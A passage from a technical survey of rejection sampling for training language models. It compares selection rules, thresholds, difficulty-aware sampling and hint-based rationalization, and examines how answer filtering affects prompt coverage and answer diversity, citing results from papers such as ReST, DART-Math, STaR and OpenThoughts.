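- One prompt in five received the same noise plus a bias, drawn from −0.75, −0.25, 0.5 and 1, that all its answers shared.
- One answer in five received noise and a bias of its own.

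They then measured the true reward, without the errors. PPO learned much more slowly and ended with a lower true reward. The biased errors also led it to a different final model. RAFT was more stable in all three cases.

The shared bias acts like a prompt offset. Adding the same number to all 32 scores for a prompt does not change which is highest, so RAFT necessarily resists it. The experiment used RAFT only with local ranking, so it does not measure how much the same bias would hurt a global rule. The independent noise is a better test, although it was mild. At temperature 1.0, the gap between the starting model's best-of-8 and best-of-32 rewards implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 within a prompt, if scores are normally distributed. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would then reduce the gain from best-of-32 by only about a sixth.

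### Rising thresholds in ReST

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) filtered all answers by a common reward threshold and tested the method on machine translation. In the Grow step, the model wrote many translations of each source sentence and a reward model scored them. In each of several Improve steps, they fine-tuned the model on the translations that scored above the threshold, raising it each time and reusing the same samples. Rewards were scaled from 0 to 1, and they took their thresholds from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99.

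Reusing the samples avoids the heavy computation needed to generate new translations. But each increase in the threshold leaves less data, and language models quickly overfit small datasets. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore started each step from the previous step's model and lowered the learning rate. They also kept the original human translations in the pool, subject to the same threshold.

For German-to-English translation, they sampled 100 candidates per sentence, which made a pool of 16 million. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average reward on held-out sentences was:

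| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| With the model's samples, unfiltered | 71.9 |
| With the model's samples, four Improve steps | 77.8 |

Most of the gain therefore came from filtering, and very little from the extra data. The gain was measured with the same reward model used for filtering, which favors the filtered model. Human raters also scored the ReST models above the model trained only on human translations, but their ranking of the ReST variants differed from the reward model's.

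Gulcehre and colleagues set the first threshold above the average reward of the whole pool, arguing that a model trained on above-average samples will improve on the average. This holds only for sentences where some translations pass and others fail. If all 100 translations of a sentence pass, the model trains on its ordinary output for that sentence, and if none pass, it gets no new data for it.

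They were aware that harder sentences might end up with no data and tried two alternatives that set a separate threshold for each sentence. One kept the translations above a given percentile for that sentence. The reward rose with the percentile and leveled off after the 90th. The other placed the threshold between the sentence's average and maximum scores:

τ = γ · max + (1 − γ) · mean.

In Lambert's matrix, γ = 0 keeps two answers to every prompt and γ = 0.5 keeps only the best one. Both alternatives gave results similar to those from the common threshold. The number of Improve steps and the schedule of thresholds had a large effect.

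This is a rare direct comparison of global and per-prompt selection, and it found little difference. That result may not carry over to chat. Translation is a single task, and the scorer had learned from human evaluations of translations, so its scores are probably comparable across sentences. The measure of success was also an average, so losses on a few hard sentences would barely change it.

### A threshold that nearly everything passes

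A threshold also does little if it is too lenient. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2027) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict the next product in a shopper's history. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, wrote five passages of reasoning for each history. The scorer measured how much each passage raised the log-probability of the product the shopper chose next, compared with predicting from the history alone.

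They compared three ways of choosing one passage per history for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning followed in every case, with identical settings. These are the results for video games:

| Selection rule | Correct product ranked first | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 2.41% | 0.0587 |
| First passage scoring above zero | 2.48% | 0.0594 |
| Highest-scoring passage, if above zero | 4.43% | 0.0746 |

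NDCG@10 gives more credit the higher the correct product ranks in the model's top ten. By this measure, the threshold improved on random choice by about 1%, while ranking the passages for each history improved on it by 27%. The threshold helped little because 94% of the passages scored above zero, so taking the first one to pass was close to choosing at random. The scores of the best and worst passages for the same history differed by 1.22 on average, and only the ranking rule used that difference.

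The study is limited evidence about rejection sampling in general because the model learned from a stronger model's passages rather than its own, and the scores reflect the later reinforcement learning as well as the selection.

A stricter threshold would have removed more passages, but scores still aren't fully comparable across histories, even after a baseline is subtracted for each one. When the product is easy to predict, no reasoning can raise its probability by much, so a high threshold would discard that history however good the reasoning was. Zhu and colleagues counted a history as saturated if the model already gave the right product a probability above about 82%. Saturated histories accounted for 1.9% of the passages for video games and 11.5% for office products.

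### When a global rule makes sense

Global rules suit scorers that use the same scale for every prompt. A verifier is the clearest example. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies ReST by using a reward of 0 or 1 for math and programming problems. Every threshold between 0 and 1 then selects the same answers. A pass means the same thing for every problem, although easy problems supply more of the data.

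A limited training budget is another reason to use top-K-overall. If the budget covers fewer examples than there are prompts, developers have to drop some prompts, and top-K-overall gives the highest total score of any set of K answers. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, describes this as optimizing for absolute quality but warns that it "can bias toward easy prompts".

Some prompts are also worth removing, such as garbled questions or problems far too hard for the model, because even their best answers are bad. A threshold removes these prompts automatically, but developers can also remove them without comparing answers across prompts. Before reinforcement learning, *ReST-RL* (2025) drops a prompt if the standard deviation of its sampled answers' rewards is below a set minimum, since the model can learn little from such small differences. It also drops a prompt if every answer's reward is below a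 minimum.

### Mixed rules

Many practical rules combine the two approaches. The simplest takes the best answer to each prompt and then discards any that score below a minimum. In Lambert's matrix, a minimum of 0.65 removes the winner for prompt 5 and keeps the other four. Meta's second filter on Llama 3's winning answers was a version of this rule. Another rule ranks all answers together but caps the number taken from each prompt.

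Developers can also correct the scores before ranking them globally. Subtracting each prompt's average removes any offset c(x). In Lambert's matrix, the five highest corrected scores (0.325, 0.275, 0.275, 0.225 and 0.15) belong to the best answers to the five prompts. Prompts whose answers vary widely can still supply more than their share of the selected answers. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation reduces this imbalance, but it also magnifies trivial differences between nearly tied answers, which is a reason to set a minimum standard deviation like the one in *ReST-RL*. Neither correction filters out prompts whose answers are all bad, so a floor on the original scores remains useful.

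Kachuee, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) tested the parts of such a rule separately in *Improving Tool Retrieval by Leveraging Large Language Models for Query Generation*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model to turn a user's request into search queries that find suitable software tools. The model wrote 24 drafts per request, and the reward measured how high the right tools ranked in the search results. Their best setting kept the highest-reward draft for each request if its reward was at least 0.05, with no percentile cut across requests. The table shows how Recall@5, the share of the right tools that appear in the first five results, changed when they altered one setting at a time.

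| Change | Tools seen in training | Unseen tools |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the top 75% across requests | −0.28% | −0.29% |
| Raise the floor to 0.3 | −0.50% | −0.01% |
| Remove the floor | −0.06% | −0.05% |
| Keep two drafts per request | −0.29% | −1.43% |

The global cut did not help, even though this reward uses a known right answer and the same scale for every request, which should favor such a cut. Most of these differences are too small to mean much with 1,776 test requests for the first column and 4,451 for the second. The exception is the loss on unseen tools from keeping a second draft. Kachuee and colleagues changed one setting at a time because a full search would have required too many resources, so they may have missed combinations that work better.

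A global ranking can use a measure other than the reward. In *EvolveSearch*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching the web. Each attempt earned 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. They kept attempts that scored at least 0.7, which meant only correct ones. For each question they then kept the attempt with the most searches, and from all the remaining attempts they took the 2,000 with the most searches.

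Zhang and colleagues report that each of the three filters improved performance with the fine-tuning set held at 2,000 examples. Global rules usually favor easy prompts, but the last filter probably counteracts this because questions that need many searches tend to be harder. It also rewards unnecessary searching, since it ranks an attempt with redundant searches above a direct one.

### Comparing selection with chance

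Lambert's code includes a random-selection control for each kind of rule. For the rule that picks the best answer to each prompt, the control picks a random answer to each prompt. For the rule that picks the top K answers overall, the control picks K random answers from the whole pool. Lambert suggests these runs as experiments and gives no results. In the lecture, Lambert says that nobody has yet produced a fully open reproduction of rejection sampling, and guesses that training the reward model involves some subtle tricks.

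The closest published equivalents are the random passages in the recommendation study and the unfiltered run of ReST. Selecting by score clearly beat the control in both cases.

In the per-prompt pair of Lambert's design, both runs train on the same prompts, so any difference in accuracy comes from the choice of answers. In the global pair, the top-K run also trains on a different mix of prompts from its control, which alone could make it more or less accurate. Another control would separate the two effects by taking the same number of answers from each prompt as top-K-overall does, but choosing them at random. For Lambert's matrix, that means two random answers to prompt 3, one each to prompts 1, 2 and 4, and none to prompt 5.

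## Which prompts survive: coverage and the pull toward easy problems

The verifier applies the same standard to every prompt, but the model passes far more often on some prompts than on others. If the selection rule keeps every passing answer, most of the data therefore comes from problems the model can already solve, and none comes from problems it failed on every attempt.

### How pass rates set the mix of prompts

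Suppose a prompt has pass rate p and the model answers it n times independently. The rule then keeps np answers on average. All n answers fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the prompt is covered, meaning that at least one of its answers enters the training data, is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 16 samples each, three prompts fare very differently:

| Pass rate | Answers kept, on average | Share of kept data | Chance of coverage | Share if each solved prompt keeps one answer |
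|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14.4 | 74% | nearly 100% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 25% | 99.7% | 44% |
| 0.02 | 0.32 | 2% | 28% | 12% |

Drawing more samples raises the chance of covering each prompt but doesn't change each prompt's share of the kept data, because np grows by the same factor for every prompt. Covering the hardest prompt with 95% probability takes 149 samples, while the middle prompt takes 9 and the easiest takes 2.

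Keeping one answer per solved prompt, as in the last column, gives those prompts equal weight. The hardest prompt benefits only in the 28% of cases where at least one of its samples passed. In the other 72%, all of its samples are wrong, so no selection rule can restore it.

In a larger set, each prompt's expected share of the data is proportional to its pass rate. The average pass rate, weighted by kept answers, is then E[p²]/E[p], which is at least as high as the unweighted average E[p]. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the hardest quarter of the prompts supplies 6% of the data and the easiest quarter supplies 44%. Yet 16 samples per prompt would cover 94% (16/17) of these prompts. A training set can therefore have high prompt coverage and still consist mostly of answers to easy problems.

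### The missing half of the hardest problems

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias in MetaMathQA, a synthetic training dataset. They examined the part in which GPT-3.5 had written new answers to the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems that people have graded for difficulty from Level 1 to Level 5. Rejection sampling had removed the wrong answers.

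Level 5 is the largest group in MATH, but 51.1% of its problems had no correct answer in MetaMathQA and so had disappeared. Answers to Level 5 problems made up only 10.5% of the data. Tong and colleagues also built their own dataset by ordinary rejection sampling, with the same number of attempts at every problem, and found a milder version of the same pattern. The table shows the percentage of problems covered at each level, with their own method in the last row:

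| Dataset | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA | 98.1 | 93.6 | 86.7 | 76.6 | 48.9 | 82.8 |
| Ordinary rejection sampling | 99.6 | 98.2 | 95.2 | 89.8 | 62.9 | 84.9 |
| DART-Math | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 99.6 |

The bias is weaker on easier datasets such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, because a model usually finds a correct answer to almost every problem.

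### Caps and round-robin selection

The simplest remedy is to keep fewer answers to easy problems. In *Beyond Human Data*, the Google DeepMind study that simplified ReST, the researchers drew 32 answers to each MATH problem and 64 to each problem in APPS, a set of programming tasks. They kept at most 10 correct answers per problem to preserve diversity and avoid overfitting on easier problems.

With 32 samples, this cap mainly affects problems with a pass rate above about 31%. For the three prompts above, it reduces the average number of kept answers from 28.8, 9.6 and 0.64 to 10, 8.8 and 0.64. The hardest prompt's share of kept answers doubles, but only from 1.6% to 3.3%. The cap did not help with problems that the model never solved. The researchers later selected the MATH problems that the model had answered correctly at least once, which left about 5,000 of the 7,500. They report no run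 without the cap, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMathInstruct-1*, did run such a comparison. They used Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, to write solutions that mix text and Python code. This gave them hundreds of correct solutions to some problems and very few to others. They needed a smaller training set and compared two ways of choosing it:

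- Naive downsampling draws solutions at random from the whole pool, which preserves the imbalance.
- Fair downsampling goes around the problems in turn, taking one unused solution from each, until the set is full.

Fair downsampling in effect caps the number of solutions per problem, and the cap rises with the size of the training set. The MATH part of the pool held 787,000 distinct solutions to 6,978 problems. A training set of 64,000 solutions has room for about nine per problem, and if a problem has fewer than nine, all of its solutions are included.

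They then trained Mistral-7B on 64,000 solutions from each of MATH and GSM8K. Fair downsampling raised accuracy from 35.0% to 37.0% on MATH and from 74.3% to 75.3% on GSM8K. As one would expect, the gain was larger on MATH, where the imbalance was worse. But each figure comes from a single training run and 1,000 test problems, so chance could explain differences this small.

### Sampling until hard problems are solved

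Tong and colleagues change the number of attempts instead. Their method, DART (difficulty-aware rejection tuning), keeps sampling a problem until it has enough correct answers. They tested two quotas:

- Uniform collects 40 correct answers to every problem.
- Prop2Diff makes the number of correct answers proportional to the problem's fail rate, the share of sampled answers that are wrong. The hardest problems get 192, and every problem gets at least one.

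They used DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, an open mathematical model with 7 billion parameters, to write all the answers and estimate the fail rates. Because the model fails some problems no matter how many times it tries, they limited the samples per problem and kept the correct answers found within that limit. Each scheme produced about 590,000 examples from the MATH and GSM8K training problems. The average number of answers per Level 5 problem was 37 under Uniform and 107 under Prop2Diff, while the average per GSM8K problem was 40 under Uniform and 8.5 under Prop2Diff.

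For the control, they made a set of the same size with the same model by ordinary rejection sampling. They then fine-tuned four base models on each set and tested them on six benchmarks. Each cell gives accuracy in percent after ordinary rejection tuning, Uniform and Prop2Diff, in that order:

| Base model | MATH | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.7 / 43.5 / 45.5 | 82.3 / 82.6 / 81.1 | 34.3 / 37.4 / 38.8 |
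| Llama 3 8B | 39.7 / 45.3 / 46.6 | 81.7 / 82.5 / 81.1 | 35.2 / 38.7 / 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0 / 52.9 / 53.6 | 88.2 / 88.2 / 86.8 | 48.3 / 49.2 / 49.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.1 / 54.9 / 56.1 | 90.3 / 90.4 / 89.6 | 48.5 / 49.1 / 49.3 |

Prop2Diff added almost 7 points on MATH and 4.5 points on average for the two weaker base models, but only about 1 point on average for the two stronger ones. For DeepSeekMath-7B, much of that gain came from a 5-point rise on one benchmark, TheoremQA. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had already learned during pre-training most of what they could from these problems, so new problems would help them more than new answers. On the easy problems in GSM8K, all four models scored slightly lower with Prop2Diff than with ordinary rejection tuning.

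The comparison is strong evidence that the mix matters because it holds the number of examples, the source model and the training problems fixed. However, it tests learning from another model's answers. The quotas were based on the pass rates of DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, and a problem that is hard for that model may not be equally hard for the model being trained.

Coverage explains only part of the benefit. When Tong and colleagues added at least one correct answer for every problem to the ordinary dataset, accuracy on MATH barely improved. They conclude that hard problems need many examples each, while easy problems need few. In small training sets, however, guaranteeing one answer to each problem under Prop2Diff raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 8 points.

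*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses extra attempts more sparingly. It gives every problem 2 attempts, the unsolved ones 10 more, and those still unsolved another 100. For the three prompts above, this takes an average of 2.1, 8.3 and 90 attempts. It covers the hardest prompt 90% of the time and almost balances the data, with an average of 1.9, 2.5 and 1.8 correct answers.

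Liu and colleagues applied the method to about 5,000 math problems, using a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had trained to check and correct its own reasoning. They kept correct answers of medium length and added them to the earlier training data. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.0% on MATH500, a sample of 500 MATH test problems, and from 62.9% to 64.4% on a set of Chinese college entrance exam questions. It fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on AIME 2024, a harder competition. They did not compare the method with ordinary rejection sampling, so it is unclear from these small, mixed changes whether the extra attempts at hard problems helped.

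### Giving the model the answer as a hint

When a model fails a problem whose correct answer is known, developers can add that answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced this step, which they call rationalization, because their training loop eventually stopped solving new problems. They keep the reasoning if it reaches the correct answer, then remove the hint from the training example, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.

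They tested it with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

| Task | Accuracy without hints | Accuracy with hints | Training problems used without hints | Training problems used with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 68.8% | 72.5% | 69.7% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K | 10.1% | 10.7% | 25.0% | 28.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, hints directly supplied 8.5% of the training problems. The rest of the increase came from problems that the improved model could now solve by itself. On GSM8K, hints supplied only 0.5%, and the run that used them also trained for 10 more rounds, so the table offers little evidence of a benefit there. Hints had their clearest effect on addition. After one round of training with them, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1% to 32%, and the model then learned to add numbers of several lengths at once. Without hints, it had to master each length before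 making progress on the next.

A model that used a hint perfectly would produce the same distribution of correct answers as rejection sampling, but with less compute because it would make no failed attempts. A real model, however, can work backward from the answer and write reasoning that it would never have produced unaided.

Toshniwal and colleagues saw an extreme form of this when they put complete reference solutions in the prompt. Coverage rose considerably, but many of the new solutions just printed the final answer, and they could not reliably filter out all the variants. They replaced the results of intermediate calculations with letters, so that "7 + 2 = 9 books" became "7 + 2 = M books". With 224 samples per problem, prompting with these masked solutions raised coverage of MATH from 80.1% to 85.9%. Models trained on the resulting data scored 77.7% on GSM8K and 37.4% on MATH, compared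 with 73.8% and 36.9% without the masked solutions.

Zelikman and colleagues preferred hints to drawing more samples at a higher temperature. Sampling at the higher temperature led to more correct answers with bad reasoning and consistently produced worse models. *Beyond Human Data* reports the same problem with hints, or rationalization, which in preliminary experiments greatly increased the number of solutions that reached the right answer by incorrect reasoning. The two groups used very different models and tasks, and neither measured how often each method produces such solutions under equal conditions.

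### The price in samples

The next table compares the schemes on the same three prompts. It assumes no limit on attempts and, for Prop2Diff, that a prompt with a fail rate of 1 is assigned 192 answers. The first three numeric columns give the average number of samples drawn for each prompt.

| Scheme | p = 0.9 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.02 | Hardest prompt covered | Hardest prompt's share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
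| 16 samples, keep all correct | 16 | 16 | 16 | 28% | 2% |
| 32 samples, keep at most 10 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 48% | 3% |
| 2, then 10, then 100 attempts | 2.1 | 8.3 | 90 | 90% | 29% |
| Uniform, 40 correct answers | 44 | 133 | 2,000 | 100% | 33% |
| Prop2Diff | 21 | 448 | 9,400 | 100% | 55% |
| One attempt, then one with a hint | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | depends on the hint | depends on the hint |

Collecting k correct answers takes k/p samples on average, so Uniform uses 92% of its samples on the hardest of these prompts. Fair downsampling needs no new samples, but it requires a large existing pool. Toshniwal and colleagues built theirs by drawing 896 samples per MATH problem across four kinds of prompt, or 6.7 million in total, which brought coverage to 93.0%.

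The last few problems require the most samples. Tong and colleagues estimate that Uniform needs about 5 million samples to fill the quota for 90% of the problems, with a limit of 2,048 per problem. Prop2Diff needs more than 15 million, with a limit of at least 8,000. For their actual datasets, they filled the quota for more than 95% of the problems, which took about 150 million samples and the equivalent of 160 days on one A100 GPU. They note that 85% or 90% might have worked about as well. They also point out that a dataset only has to be generated once and can then be used in many training runs. This is less true of expert iteration, where developers draw new samples from each improved model.

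### Evidence that coverage matters less than it seems

The largest set of experiments on this kind of data casts doubt on the value of filtering itself. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on training data for reasoning models. They typically fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples written by DeepSeek-R1, then tested it on eight benchmarks in math, code and science.

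The OpenThoughts project tested answer filters by generating 63,200 answers, applying a filter and drawing 31,600 from what remained. In math, training on a random half of the answers gave an average benchmark score of 64.8%. Keeping only answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct gave 61.4%, and training on all 63,200 unfiltered answers gave 65.6%. Some filters did better in code and science than in math, but none clearly beat keeping everything. The project's first dataset, with 114,000 examples, had removed answers that failed a check. Its third, with 1.2 million, used no answer filter and included 16 answers to each question.

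Without a filter, every question survives. Difficulty bias may partly explain why filtering did not help, since a correctness filter removes more answers to hard questions than to easy ones. Guha and colleagues did not test this explanation. GPT-4o-mini may also have rejected correct answers that it could not verify, which would happen less often if answers were compared with known ones.

These results apply best to a student learning from a strong teacher, whose wrong answers are fairly rare and may contain useful reasoning. But if a model trains on its own output and solves a problem 2% of the time, an unfiltered set would contain 49 wrong answers to that problem for every correct one.

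Guha and colleagues also found that the number of different questions mattered little. They fixed the training set at 31,600 examples, so using 16 answers per question left room for only about 2,000 questions. In science, without removing duplicate questions, this gave an average score of 35.7%, compared with 35.5% for one answer per question. Similarly, *Beyond Human Data* reports a significant gain from a single round of training on 1,000 MATH problems. Training on 4,000 problems did slightly worse than training on 2,000, which the researchers suspect was noise.

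Both studies reduced the number of prompts without meaning to change their difficulty, whereas rejection sampling loses the hard prompts first. Losing prompts may therefore do little harm as long as the remaining ones have the right mix of difficulty. Difficulty clearly mattered in the OpenThoughts experiments, where Guha and colleagues tried many ways to choose questions. The best method for code was to keep the questions GPT-4o-mini rated hardest. For math and science, it was to keep the questions to which a language model wrote the longest answers. Compared with random choice, the best method improved results by about 4% for math and 6% for code.

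### Which difficulty helps most

A simple calculation suggests why moderately hard prompts might be the most useful when developers keep every correct answer. For a prompt with pass rate p, moving the model all the way to its correct answers requires a KL divergence of log(1/p). This is 0.11 nats at a pass rate of 0.9 and 3.9 nats at 0.02, so an answer to an easy prompt has little left to teach. But an easy prompt also supplies more answers, in proportion to p. The total that training could gain from the prompt is therefore proportional to

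p · log(1/p),

which is highest at a pass rate of 1/e, or about 37%. By this measure, the easiest of the three prompts supplies 74% of the data but only 18% of the possible gain, while the middle prompt accounts for 68%. If every prompt supplies the same number of answers, the factor p drops out and the hardest prompt accounts for 75%. The calculation concerns fit to the training data, and improvement on new problems may follow a different pattern.

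The results by difficulty in *Beyond Human Data* are consistent with it. The researchers grouped MATH problems by how often the base model solved them. Accuracy rose in every group, most on problems the base model solved 25% to 75% of the time. These results show which problems the model improved on, but the training problems that caused the improvement may be different. Success rates near 0% or 100% may also simply be harder to raise.

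In studies that changed the training mix, harder problems gave better results. Prop2Diff beat Uniform by 1.0 to 1.4 points on average for the two weaker base models and by 0.2 points for the two stronger ones, and in OpenThoughts the hardest code questions worked best. In both cases a stronger source model could supply answers to problems that the student might seldom have solved. In self-training, the few correct answers to the hardest problems take the most samples to find and are the most likely to rest on faulty reasoning. Some reinforcement learning methods drop prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. None of these studies trained on one range of pass rates at a time with the number of examples held fixed, which would be the most direct test.

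## How selection narrows the range of answers

A prompt can stay in the training data while the answers to it become more alike. A model that once gave several kinds of good answer may come to give only one. This hurts users who want alternatives, for example when brainstorming or writing fiction. It also makes best-of-n and rejection sampling less effective, because the best of 16 near-copies of one answer is hardly better than the rest.

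### Two kinds of variety and how to measure them

Variety within a prompt is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ, and variety across prompts is how much its answers differ from one prompt to another. A model that has a different reply for each question, but repeats that reply whenever the question is asked, has plenty of variety across prompts and none within them.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. To measure variety within prompts, they scored each set of 16 answers and averaged the scores. To measure variety across prompts, they took one answer to each prompt and scored the 500 answers together.

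Researchers use three main kinds of score:

- Distinct n-grams are the different runs of n words in a set of texts, as a share of all such runs. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so this share falls with length unless researchers correct for it.
- Embedding measures use a neural network that turns each answer into a vector, with similar vectors for similar meanings. The average distance between vectors is one such measure. Another, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different answers: 1 if 16 answers are identical, and 16 if they have nothing in common.
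- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is right. It has the same formula as prompt coverage: 1 − (1 − p)^k for a problem with pass rate p.

Pass@k is only an indirect measure of variety. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that it depends only on the pass rate. A model that solves a problem half the time has the same pass@k whether it uses one method or ten.

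### How a consistent taste removes equal alternatives

Suppose a model answers a question in prose half the time and with a bulleted list half the time, and people find the two equally good. If the reward model always scores lists slightly higher, best-of-4 returns prose only when all four samples are prose, which happens 6.25% of the time (0.5⁴). It returns a list the other 93.75% of the time. With 16 samples, it returns prose about once in 65,000 prompts. The size of the score gap makes no difference, because the best-of-n distribution depends only on rank.

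The effective number of styles is 1 divided by the chance that two answers share a style. In this example, best-of-4 reduces it from 2 to 1.13.

Most scorer preferences are less consistent. Suppose that the share of answers that are lists rises evenly from 35% at the bottom of the scorer's ranking to 65% at the top. A random list then outscores a random prose answer 60% of the time. The best of four samples is at the 80th percentile on average, so 59% of winners are lists (35% plus 0.8 × 30%). Increasing n brings this share closer to 65% but never above it, although further rounds of training can raise it past 65%.

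The effect on variety across prompts depends on whether the reward model favors the same style for every prompt. If it always scores lists highest, lists take over the training set. If it scores lists highest for recipes and prose highest for advice, each prompt loses a style, but both styles remain common in the training set.

A reward model can learn a bias toward conventional answers from human comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favor answers that are more probable under a base model, even among equally correct answers. A reward model that predicted human choices perfectly would then still score conventional answers higher.

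### What a pass/fail filter loses

A verifier does not rank correct answers, so keeping every answer that passes leaves the expected proportions among correct answers unchanged. Total variety usually falls because the filter removes wrong answers, as intended. The mix of methods can also shift. If a model uses two methods equally often and they succeed 60% and 30% of the time, the first supplies two thirds of the training data.

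Chance causes further losses when samples are few. A method that accounts for 10% of a problem's correct answers has a 66% chance of being absent from a set of 4 correct answers, and a 19% chance with 16. The model may still learn the method from other problems. But if it memorizes the answers to each problem, variety falls on average. For two equally common methods and m correct answers, the expected chance that two answers drawn from the memorized set use the same method is

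1/2 + 1/(2m).

With m = 4 this is 62.5% instead of 50%, so the effective number of methods falls from 2 to 1.6. Skobelev and colleagues show more generally that random variation between training sets always makes a fitted model repeat itself more on average, while systematic errors in the fit can increase or decrease repetition.

Duplicates waste training data. If a model writes one solution 49 times and four others once each, developers train on 53 examples but only five distinct solutions. The first solution makes up 92% of the examples because the model wrote it that often, so the filter has not yet narrowed the range of answers. However, training on one text 49 times makes it easy for the model to memorize.

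Fine-tuning on the selected answers can overfit. The training loss keeps falling as the model gives those answers more probability, and this probability has to come from other answers, including good ones that sampling missed.

### Evidence from chat and summarization

RAFT keeps the answer that a reward model ranks highest, so it should be vulnerable to a consistent taste. Dong and colleagues compared the wording of their models' answers on about 4,600 test prompts:

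| Model | Different words per 100 | Distinct word pairs | Word pairs that occur once | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.7 | 25.0% | 110,759 | 145 |
| RAFT, temperature 0.7, n = 8 | 58.1 | 23.0% | 109,373 | 161 |
| RAFT, temperature 0.85, n = 8 | 58.8 | 23.7% | 112,235 | 158 |
| RAFT, temperature 0.85, n = 32 | 58.9 | 24.5% | 111,219 | 150 |
| RAFT, temperature 1.0, n = 8 | 60.5 | 26.3% | 117,588 | 146 |
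| RAFT, temperature 1.0, n = 32 | 61.1 | 25.8% | 123,576 | 156 |
| PPO | 59.7 | 26.2% | 102,437 | 128 |

When the training answers were generated at temperature 0.7, variety fell on all three measures in the table and on two others that count single words. At 1.0, it rose on all five. PPO had a high share of distinct word pairs, partly because its answers were shorter, but it had the fewest pairs that occurred only once.

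These figures measure variety across prompts, so they would not show whether a RAFT model had begun to give almost the same answer each time to a given prompt.

Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern for best-of-n without fine-tuning. They trained LLaMA-7B models to summarize Reddit posts and compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model. PPO greatly reduced the variety of wording and meaning among answers to the same prompt, and slightly reduced it across different prompts. Best-of-16 had about as much variety across prompts as the supervised model, or more. The methods did not differ meaningfully on a third measure, which is based on contradictions between answers.

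Best-of-16 and PPO both used a reward model, so the reward model alone cannot explain why PPO's answers lost variety across prompts. Kirk and colleagues did not report how much best-of-16's answers varied within each prompt, which is where selection acts. Their result and RAFT's are both what one would expect if the style the reward model scores highest depends on the prompt, and neither rules out a large loss of variety within prompts.

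Kirk and colleagues also ran initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences in variety. They suspect their measures work poorly on longer answers.

### When accuracy rises and pass@k falls

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on 30,000 rephrased math problems with worked solutions. Single-answer accuracy kept rising over ten epochs, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell.

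This can happen when training makes pass rates more unequal. Suppose that a model solves each of two problems 50% of the time. Its accuracy is 50% and its average pass@8 is 99.6%. If training raises one pass rate to 95% and lowers the other to 15%, accuracy improves to 55% but pass@8 falls to 86%. Dang and colleagues prove a general limit. If m is the average failure rate and v is the variance of pass rates across problems, then

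average pass@k ≤ 1 − (m² + v)^(k/2)

for k of 2 or more. Training that lowers m can therefore still reduce pass@k if it raises v enough.

They also sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. During training, the solutions became less varied in their final answers, sequences of calculations and meaning, and the model approached a single line of reasoning for each problem. The training solutions did not come from the models themselves, so this experiment isolates the effect of fine-tuning.

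Rejection sampling on a model's own answers can also narrow their range. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own correct solutions to programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four samples per problem, accuracy on similar test problems rose from 0.5% to 0.7% and pass@8 from 3.6% to 4.9%, but pass@64 fell from 21.9% to 19.8%.

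Rath and colleagues found the opposite for variety. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 grade-school math problems, keeping the shortest correct answer out of eight. They compared this with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. Each method had three runs:

| Method | Change in different final answers per problem | Accuracy | Pass@8 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
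| Rejection sampling | +0.56 | 57.1% | 91.0% | 97.2% |
| GRPO | −1.30 | 63.4% | 91.4% | 96.9% |

Much of the difference in the first column comes from errors. Each problem has one right answer, so a less accurate model produces more distinct answers, and rejection sampling left the model slightly less accurate than before. But among correct solutions alone, Rath and colleagues still found GRPO's wording about 15% less varied than that of rejection sampling. This difference did not show up in pass@8 or pass@32.

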